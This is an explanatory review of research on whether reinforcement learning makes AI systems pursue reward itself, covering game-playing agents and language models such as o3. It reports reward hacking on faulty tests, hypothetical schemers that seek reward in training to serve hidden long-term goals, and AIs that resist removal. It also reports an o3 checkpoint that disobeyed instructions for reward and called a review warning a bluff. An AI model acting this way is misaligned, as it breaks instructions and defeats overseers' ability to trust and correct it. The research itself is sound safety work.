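A trained AI's behavior often doesn't show whether its goal is reward itself. A coding model whose programs pass their tests may be aiming for correct programs, passed tests or a high score. Researchers disagree about which of these goals reinforcement learning tends to produce, and two claims in the dispute are easy to confuse. One, known as the reward hypothesis, is that any goal amounts to maximizing some reward. The other is that a system trained on a reward ends up with that reward as its goal.

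### Whether reward can express every goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time.

If a goal is just a policy that someone wants, we can trivially express any goal as a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the reward can be +1 for each action the policy would choose and −1 for any other. Armstrong and Mindermann used nearly the same trick to fit a reward to any behavior, and it is just as uninformative here.

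In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat goals as preferences between outcomes, including uncertain ones. They conclude that a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step, not on earlier history, can capture these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in economics. The fifth requires, roughly, that postponing two outcomes by one step shrink the difference between them by the discount factor γ.

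People's goals may not satisfy these axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to completeness, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two outcomes. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast, have no common measure. Another axiom, independence, conflicts with how many people treat risk. They prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a higher average payoff, but choose the riskier option when both are unlikely to pay off. Abel and colleagues want researchers to notice what they lose by writing a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they don't reject the hypothesis outright.

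Some goals fail for a simpler reason, which is that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can express them. Suppose an experimenter wants a rat to press the same lever in the evening as in the morning but doesn't care which lever. If always pressing left and always pressing right are both optimal, the two levers must be equally good at each time of day. A rat that presses left in the morning and right in the evening then gets just as much reward, even though the experimenter didn't want that. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. A reward that also depended on the morning's press would solve the lever problem, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that giving up the Markov property opens up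 many more options.

These results concern which goals a designer can express as a reward. A reward for pellets may perfectly express the goal of getting pellets, but a rat trained with it may still press the lever for the click. We therefore learn very little about what trained systems pursue from knowing whether the reward hypothesis is true.

### The case for reward as a learned goal

The argument that training tends to make reward a goal has two premises and a conclusion:

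1. Training favors policies that score well.
2. A policy that aims at reward scores well wherever there is reward to get.
3. So training favors policies that aim at reward.

The second premise is more plausible when the reward is flawed. Suppose 5% of the problems in a coding model's training have a faulty test that fails correct programs. A model that aims only to write correct programs can score at most 95%. A model that aims at reward can notice the faulty tests and write whatever passes them, so it can reach 100%. Aiming at reward also works in mathematics, customer service and games, while aiming to write correct programs is no use in most of them. Any other goal seems likely to miss some reward, and training will then push against it.

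### Turner's reply

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't pursue reward. The argument was mainly about policy-gradient methods, where reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action. Under Turner's proposed behavioral test, an agent pursues reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. For example, someone who goes out for pizza is pursuing reward if they would rather have the reward signal without the pizza than the pizza without the signal.

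When this person takes a bite, the taste triggers a reward signal, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, which might include "the pizza shop is nearby" or an impulse to raise the slice to the mouth. These are about friends, shops and pizza, so the person becomes better at getting pizza with friends. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and in time they might come to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations already at work, and that early in training these are probably not about reward.

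Turner's example for AI is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations concern trash and cans, so the button strengthens those computations. Later the robot may work out that the button changes its own network. It could then press the button itself, but nothing in its training has made it care about being changed. If it cares about clearing trash, it has a reason not to press the button, since it can foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores trash.

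One objection is that an early version of the robot might think "if I put this away, I will get reward" and have that thought reinforced. Turner replied that in a blue room, the robot could equally well think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", which would also come true every time. There seemed to be no more reason to expect one thought than the other.

Turner accepts that training selects for high reward but argues that selecting for something need not produce a system that aims at it. Evolution selected animals for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on, but did not produce animals that aim to maximize it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for any proxy that always comes with it, such as going to red things when the only rewarded object is also the only red one.

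Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume a learner that keeps trying every action in every situation. Any real agent that did so would soon die, so the proofs don't settle the matter in favor of the first argument. Turner argues that the same reasoning would imply that a person must become a drug addict. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a learner using such an algorithm would eventually go there.

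The evolution analogy shows that the conclusion needs more than the two premises, but it doesn't show how often selection for reward produces an agent that aims at reward. The two cases also differ in an important way. Our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they had no desire for it that evolution could strengthen, whereas a language model has read about graders, scores and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward.

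In the pizza test, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That would count against Turner's argument if pleasure were the reward signal, but the experiments on liking and "wanting" suggest it isn't. The rats that learned to press a lever for stimulation of their dopamine neurons are a more direct counterexample. Turner allows for this kind of case too, and recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to it.

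### Thoughts about reward from pretraining

In 2025 Turner added a note to the original argument. Turner had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would let a language model think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning. Training on human feedback might well reinforce such thoughts, but whether it does is an empirical question. The blue wall is therefore no longer a good comparison for language models, though the rest of the argument still stands. If reward strengthens what is already there, a model's goals after training may depend on what it tended to think about before.

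Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrated this in 2026 with a small mathematical model. A policy chooses between three options, and training adjusts a score for each one. The higher an option's score compared with the others, the more often the policy chooses it. At each step,

change in an option's score ∝ probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

In one of the group's examples, the AI can fail at a task, attempt it faithfully or cheat. Failure earns a reward of 0, and cheating always earns 1. A faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average, because the AI can solve only 80% of the problems that way. The table shows the formula's results for three possible starting points.

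| Point in training | Chance of faithful attempt | Chance of cheating | Change for faithful attempt | Change for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly failing, cheating rare | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.065 | +0.009 |
| Mostly failing, both equally common | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.036 | +0.046 |
| No failures left | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.018 | +0.018 |

In the first row, cheating earns more reward, but training strengthens the faithful approach seven times as much because the AI tries it nine times as often. In the last row, the average reward has risen to 0.82, so a faithful attempt scores below average and training starts to favor cheating. With enough training in this model, cheating always becomes the dominant approach. Turner's argument fits the first row and the argument from selection fits the last, so which one applies to an AI depends partly on how long it is trained.

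If two options earn the same reward, neither gains an advantage by scoring better, and whichever was more common at the start becomes even more common. Geodesic applied this to two motivations, one that leads an AI to complete tasks both in training and elsewhere, and one that leads it to complete them only in training. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two looked the same in training but behaved differently afterwards. Geodesic says this doesn't prove anything about real language models, but it cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, who built language models with mixed motivations and saw similar learning.

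### Learning within a run

Critics of Turner also argue that a trained network may be able to learn on its own. Suppose only the left of two buttons gives a reward, and policy-gradient training teaches a simple network to press it. If the experimenters stop the training and move the reward to the right button, the network keeps pressing left. A network like Jensen's, which receives its past rewards as inputs, can adapt if it was trained on many such switches. After perhaps five failures it starts to press right, although its parameters don't change.

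Both networks came from the same training method, so we can't tell from the method whether a system will respond to changes in reward. We can be less sure that the second network has reward as its goal. The number it receives always agrees with the buttons' true payoffs, so the network might be pursuing the number or using it as evidence about the buttons. False reports of reward alone wouldn't separate these possibilities, because a network using the number as evidence would follow them too. The experimenters would also have to show the network the true payoffs and see whether it followed those or the false reports.

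### Motivations that fit training equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) includes most of these considerations. The model treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some outcome.

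Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram to judge how well a motivation would do. For a coding agent, actions lead to passed tests and to a favorable score from a reward model. Both lead to reward, which leads to influence over how the AI behaves once it is in use, and that influence has long-term effects on the world. Three families of motivation do as well as possible in this diagram.

Fitness-seekers pursue influence itself or a close cause of it, and reward-seekers are the best-known example. Schemers pursue a consequence of influence, such as a distant future with many paperclips, and seek reward in training so that they can later bring it about. The third family, called kludges, are patchworks of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model elsewhere, that together happen to earn the maximum reward.

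A motivation outside these families can lead to high reward under some conditions and low reward under others. An AI that wanted a high number in the training log would earn full reward if it could raise the number only by passing tests. If it could edit the log directly, it would do that instead, and training would no longer strengthen that motivation.

The families would act alike in training, but a developer could try to tell them apart with an "honest test", in which the developer credibly offers the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

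| Motivation | What it pursues | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | reward now | accepts |
| Influence-seeker (another fitness-seeker) | continued influence over the AI's behavior | declines, to avoid removal |
| Schemer | a long-term outcome that requires influence | probably declines |
| Kludge | whatever narrower motivation applies | depends on the patchwork |

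An AI that declines might also have the motivations its developers intended. Those motivations usually don't earn the most reward, because doing what the developers want earns less wherever the reward is flawed. But training is rarely thorough enough to eliminate every motivation that falls short of the maximum. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned more reward. Developers can also change the instructions so that the rewarded behavior counts as obeying them, which lets an obedient model earn high reward.

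Several families do equally well, so other factors have to decide between them. One general motivation may take fewer parameters to store than a patchwork, which would favor fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term goals than things close to reward, which favors schemers. A schemer has to reason from a long-term goal to the need for reward every time, and a network under pressure to be quick might skip that step, which favors fitness-seekers and, even more, patchworks of quick habits. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations, so the model helps organize the debate but doesn't settle it.

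Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward is only one of the things a fitness-seeker might want. An AI might want reward over a whole episode, or it might want the best return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the two are equal for every action, so training cannot favor one over the other. An AI might also care only about staying in use. If developers detect reward-seekers and train the behavior away, they may be left with AIs that want to stay in use, which are harder to detect.

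In the behavioral selection model, Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to describe how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs. They don't claim that anything inside the AI resembles a motivation or a belief. Even a tendency to close brackets counts as one. They note that one could describe any behavior as a collection of motivations to do exactly what the AI does in each context. Empty goals of this sort were also a problem for earlier attempts to infer goals from behavior. So when the model predicts a reward-seeker, it predicts how an AI will act in new situations, and showing that the AI acts for the sake of reward requires separate evidence.

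The model also leaves out the order in which an AI learns things. If training penalizes an early, clumsy cheat, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their approach won't help much if this happens often. Turner had essentially this situation in mind, where what training can strengthen depends on what it has strengthened before.

### When a trait spreads

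The argument from selection can be made more exact with a result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In simplified form,

change in how common a trait is ∝ covariance of the trait with reward

For example, a model writes eight programs. Its reasoning mentions the grader in four of them, and three of those pass. Only one of the other four passes. The covariance between mentioning the grader and passing is 3/8 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125, so training makes reasoning about the grader more common, even though no one rewards it directly. If three of the other four programs had also passed, the covariance would be zero and training would not make this reasoning more common, even though 75% of the programs written with it passed.

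This exposes a gap in the second premise of the case for reward as a goal. Aiming at reward has to score better than whatever else the model might do, not just score well. On a problem with sound tests, a model that simply programs competently may score just as well.

The experiments in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* began with a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. They then added a trait that correlated with quality to varying degrees but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation closely tracked both changes. When no action displayed the trait at the start, it never appeared. Turner's argument relied on the same point, that training can't strengthen a thought the agent never has.

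### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, asks what happens when a model trains on many kinds of task at once. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. In each environment, let p be the chance that the model reasons this way on a given attempt. Let S be its average reward when it does (its reward-seeking skill) and L its average reward when it doesn't (its local skill). Then

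average reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

All three quantities can change during training. To keep them between 0 and 1, the model tracks their log-odds, which for p is log(p / (1 − p)). If training follows the gradient of the average reward in a single environment, the log-odds change at these rates:

rate for p = p(1 − p)(S − L)

rate for S = p × S(1 − S)

rate for L = (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

The first rate is the covariance from the Price equation, applied to the trait of reasoning about reward. Under the other two, each skill improves faster the more the model uses it. *Physics of RL* also gives each skill its own ease of learning, which is set to 1 here for simplicity.

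What the model learns in one environment can transfer to others. In the case that most favors reward-seeking, everything it learns about seeking reward transfers to all the other environments, and none of its local skill does. With N similar environments, the first two rates are then N times as large, while the third stays the same.

Suppose a model reasons about reward on 1% of attempts at first. Its average reward is 0.5 when it does and 0.2 when it doesn't. The last column gives the results of applying the equations from that starting point.

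| Environments | Initial rate for p | Initial rate for S | Initial rate for L | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.158 | L catches up with S while p is still about 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.158 | L catches up with S when p is about 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.297 | 0.25 | 0.158 | p passes 50% while L is still about 0.3 |

With one environment, the model gets good at the task long before reward-seeking can spread. After that, thinking about reward no longer helps, and p begins to fall. With 100 environments, the model has to learn each local skill separately, but all 100 reinforce reward-seeking, so it takes over before the local skills are good enough to compete.

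The first two rates depend on N multiplied by p, at least while p is small. A model that reasoned about reward on only 0.1% of attempts would therefore need about 1,000 environments to start at the same speeds. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its simulations. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it wins, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern persisted when the environments varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another.

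Reward-seeking can also spread in a single environment if the local skill improves slowly, or if the model learns to seek reward so quickly that an initial disadvantage disappears.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than other skills. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably transfers very well too. The same is true of reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. If these skills transfer as well as reasoning about reward does, the third rate also grows with N, and the advantage of variety largely disappears. The same reader objected that the model leaves out the extra work of reasoning about reward. If a reward-seeker still has to be able to do the task, a network may do better to improve at the task directly.

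*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that ordinary improvement at a task does not make the reward-seeking approach to it any better. But a model that reasons about its grader presumably still uses what it knows about programming. Relaxing this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to prevail in training. The definition of a reward-seeker also includes harmless models, such as one that works out what a good grader would want and then does it.

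Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general approach called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on language models in several kinds of reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help show whether varied training favors reasoning about reward, which a calculation from three made-up starting values cannot show. They might also show whether such training favors other habits that work across environments, such as doing one's job well.

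Results from real models are mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. The two results may be compatible. If the mathematical models are roughly right, the outcome should depend on how varied each model's training was, how often it reasoned about its grader before that training, and whether that reasoning raised its score.

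## What small game-playing agents learned to pursue

Language models are too large to inspect fully, and their training covers too many tasks for anyone to list everything that correlated with reward. Small agents that play simple video games avoid both problems. Researchers know exactly what the agents were rewarded for, can build any test level they like, and can read or change every number inside the network.

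### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay next to a wall at the far right. In test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

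An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

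During training, the coin, the wall and the right end of the level always appeared together, much as the pellet and the click do for a rat. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

| Possible goal | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
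| Getting the coin | ruled out as the main goal, since the agent ran past it |
| Reaching the wall | ruled out, since the agent ran through it |
| Moving right | fits all the tests |
| Getting reward, with a mistaken belief about where it comes from | not ruled out by the agent's movements alone |
| No goal, only a habit of running right and avoiding danger | not ruled out |

The agent was an actor-critic system, and its critic, the part that estimates value, provides some evidence about the fourth possibility. The critic estimated value to be much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate typically peaked just before the agent reached it, but the agent kept running. The agent never received its reward as an input, so the critic's estimate was the closest thing it had to a belief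 about where reward comes from. Its actions did not follow that estimate, so it probably wasn't seeking reward in the wrong place. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that its goal was to reach the wall.

The fifth possibility is harder to exclude. Swapping the left and right buttons to see whether the agent adjusted, as a psychologist might, would not help, because this agent saw one frame at a time and had no memory, so it could not have discovered the swap. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether some reward explains the agent's path better than a fixed set of responses does. They applied it only to paths they had generated themselves in a small grid world, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex games.

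### How much variety it takes

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to ignore it. An agent that ignores moved coins still hits about half of them, so it would lose only about 1% of the available reward. Evidently this small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent pursued. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

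*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention to both kinds of agent. An agent passes, meaning it intended to get the coin, if it would change its policy when guaranteed the coin. With a coin directly in front of it, the original agent still headed for the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. The agent with more varied training did not head for the end in that situation, so it passed.

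Variety doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, varying its position within a region at the top right. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that helps explain why. If the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the true goal from the proxy, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. So if training stops within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can still be pursuing the proxy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will be. With α at 0.02, the theorem would have allowed the CoinRun agent to keep ignoring the coin.

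One remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent heads for the corner instead of the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. In experiments, agents trained this way pursued the proxy less often than agents trained on random levels, but some still did. The method also requires a reward that is correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds.

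An agent can also learn to pursue a means to reward as a proxy for the reward itself. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest required a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

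### What earlier training leaves behind

Langosco and colleagues' agents learned from a single kind of task, while developers train language models in several stages. Brown and Young studied the effect of such stages on 108 small maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. Afterward, Brown and Young put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

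The agents' choices were fairly coherent, although nothing in their training had required this. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs they had left out. Shape usually influenced the choices more than color. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to seek yellow lines favored color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue.

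Features that an agent learned to seek in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, even if the second object did not have them. They could also interfere with new learning. If an agent learns to seek red crosses and then black crosses, the shape already leads it to the right object, so black gains much less value than it would if the two objects had nothing in common. This closely resembles the blocking effect in rats. Models of animal learning partly inspired Brown and Young's method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. Because earlier training still affects what an agent values, two agents with the same most recent reward can pursue different things, so an observer would also need to know the order of their training.

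### Finding the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze networks trained by Langosco and colleagues. This network had always found its cheese within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Alex Turner, who had argued that trained agents generally don't pursue reward, supervised the project.

The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese by using three distances. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was nearer in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to it. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the maze determined which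 one it pursued.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw high values where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those channels with values recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

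The researchers could also redirect the network by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to 5.5. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers scored these edits by the typical probability of each correct step along the direct route, averaged over all target squares. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. These scores are probabilities per step, not arrival rates. At 0.647 a step, the network has only about a 1.3% chance of taking ten correct steps in a row, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

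The edit seems to have worked by making the network act as if the cheese were in a different place, rather than by giving it a new goal. When the researchers subtracted the pattern that cheese normally adds to the layer, the network often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding more of the pattern did not make it seek cheese more. In the terms Heyes and Dickinson use for rats, these edits look more like changes to a belief about where the cheese is than to a desire for it. They are still good evidence that cheese was one of the network's goals, because its route depended on where it represented the cheese to be.

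*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes attempts to make a robot pick up an apple when it has been told to pick up a banana. Only one of the methods would change the robot's goal, because it changes what the robot's model represents as the target. Others change where the model represents the target to be.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

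In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player has to push boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent consisting only of a network that updates its internal state several times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

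The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that were given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

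To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's internal state to represent the short route as one it would never take and the long route as the one it would start on. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

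| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the successful trials, the edit made the agent take a worse route, but the agent still got every box onto a target. This is what one would expect if it was choosing its moves to solve the puzzle.

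In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a similar network stores its plan in individual channels, which researchers can read without a probe. Erasing what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers found the same kind of channels in four other networks.

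They also changed channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for channels that store the routes of boxes, and 99.7% of the time for one group of channels that stores only the next move. A stored next move is closer to a command to a muscle than to a goal, even though editing it changed the action more reliably. To count as evidence of a goal, an edit should redirect many later actions toward the same outcome, and those actions should differ when the agent starts somewhere else.

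### Information a network has but does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on what a network does, as *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) points out. *STAGE* (2026) describes a possible case in a robot-control model whose internal states reveal which object it is supposed to handle. The researchers copied states from a run with a different target into 100 runs, and the robot's action shifted toward the action for the new target in only 37. This preliminary check covered a single layer, so the target may influence the robot through another part of the model.

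The best layer for reading a network's goal may also differ from the best layer for changing it. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited colored locations in a certain order. The data contained no rewards or descriptions of the agents' goals. In a grid world, the researchers could use probes to decode which location an agent was heading for, from the middle layers through to the last. They then inserted a small module for each location, which altered the network's activity to make the network head there. The modules worked best near the middle layers. By switching them on in new orders, the researchers got the network to complete longer sequences than it had seen in training. But they had trained the modules on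 expert behavior, so some of the direction may have come from the modules rather than the network.

Researchers have begun to use similar methods on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a model's map of a grid world, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) moves internal states between prompts to steer a model toward a sub-goal.

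*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that looking for goals inside a system assumes that goals are internal states, when they might emerge from how the system interacts with its surroundings. The CoinRun agent could be an example, since it may have had only a tendency to keep moving right and no internal representation of the right-hand end of the level. This is a good reason not to conclude that an agent lacks a goal just because nobody has found one inside it. But the objection does not weaken the evidence from the maze and Sokoban networks, where researchers changed a representation and the agent went somewhere else.

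A network may use a representation in some decisions and override it in others. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that the network behind the chess engine Leela represents future moves and that these representations affect the move it chooses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can look as many as seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the winning move in its middle layers and then chose another. The final layers tended to favor safer moves. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

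Someone who saw only the moves would probably have concluded that the network had missed the win. The internal evidence rules that out, but it does not show whether the network was trying to win with a bias toward safety or also had safety as a goal. The network's estimates favored the winning move in 97% of the puzzles, which suggests that safety was a bias rather than a goal. In CoinRun, however, the critic's estimates were a poor guide to what the agent pursued.

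## Whether language models pursue their graders' approval

A coding model that aims to write correct programs and one that aims to please its grader will write the same programs as long as the tests are sound, so a developer can't tell them apart by watching them work. But the developer can change what a model believes about its grader. If the model aims for approval, its behavior should change with that belief.

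Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a program that scores the model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model after release. The CoinRun agent, which earned its training reward by running right, would not count as reward-seeking. A model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats, so the researchers measure reward-seeking only for particular kinds of task.

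### Telling a model what its grader rewards

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what earns reward is to tell it in the prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model received an instruction and a hint that an odd number would earn the reward. Following the hint meant disobeying the instruction. The experiment used early and late checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a stage that trained only capabilities, not safety. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version of o3.

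The late checkpoint did not follow the hint when the prompt called the number a cost or a loss instead of a reward, so it was not simply following any hint it could find. This resembles a devaluation test, since the new label changes what the number is worth but leaves the hint just as easy to follow. The checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt described doing so as misaligned, or warned that a human would review the reasoning behind any disobedient response. In some cases, it dismissed the warning as a bluff in its written reasoning.

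Højmark and colleagues gave short programming problems to an early and a late checkpoint of o3 and to GPT-5.5, a later model. A note in the prompt said that the grader preferred one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Both o3 checkpoints favored the grader's style in every condition, but the early one often did so more strongly than the late one, and the size of the effect depended on where in the prompt the note appeared. With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader's style by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added one line that encouraged it to wonder what the task was really about, it favored the opposite style by 9 and 5 points.

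A capable model may recognize such a conflict as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it would have looked loyal to users while acting as a reward-seeker does.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the belief through training. They generated thousands of imitation news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the grader rewarded a certain coding style, and trained the model further to predict their text. The prompt for a programming problem then didn't need to mention the grader.

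The researchers chose coding styles that don't affect whether a program is correct. In Python, for example, a list can be built with a single expression, called a comprehension, or with a longer for-loop. But a model that writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them may still be trying to please users, if it infers that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After learning of a fictional European regulation that favored comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and used them.

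The researchers therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The second copy's documents reverse the preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the result as

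grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it follows neither.

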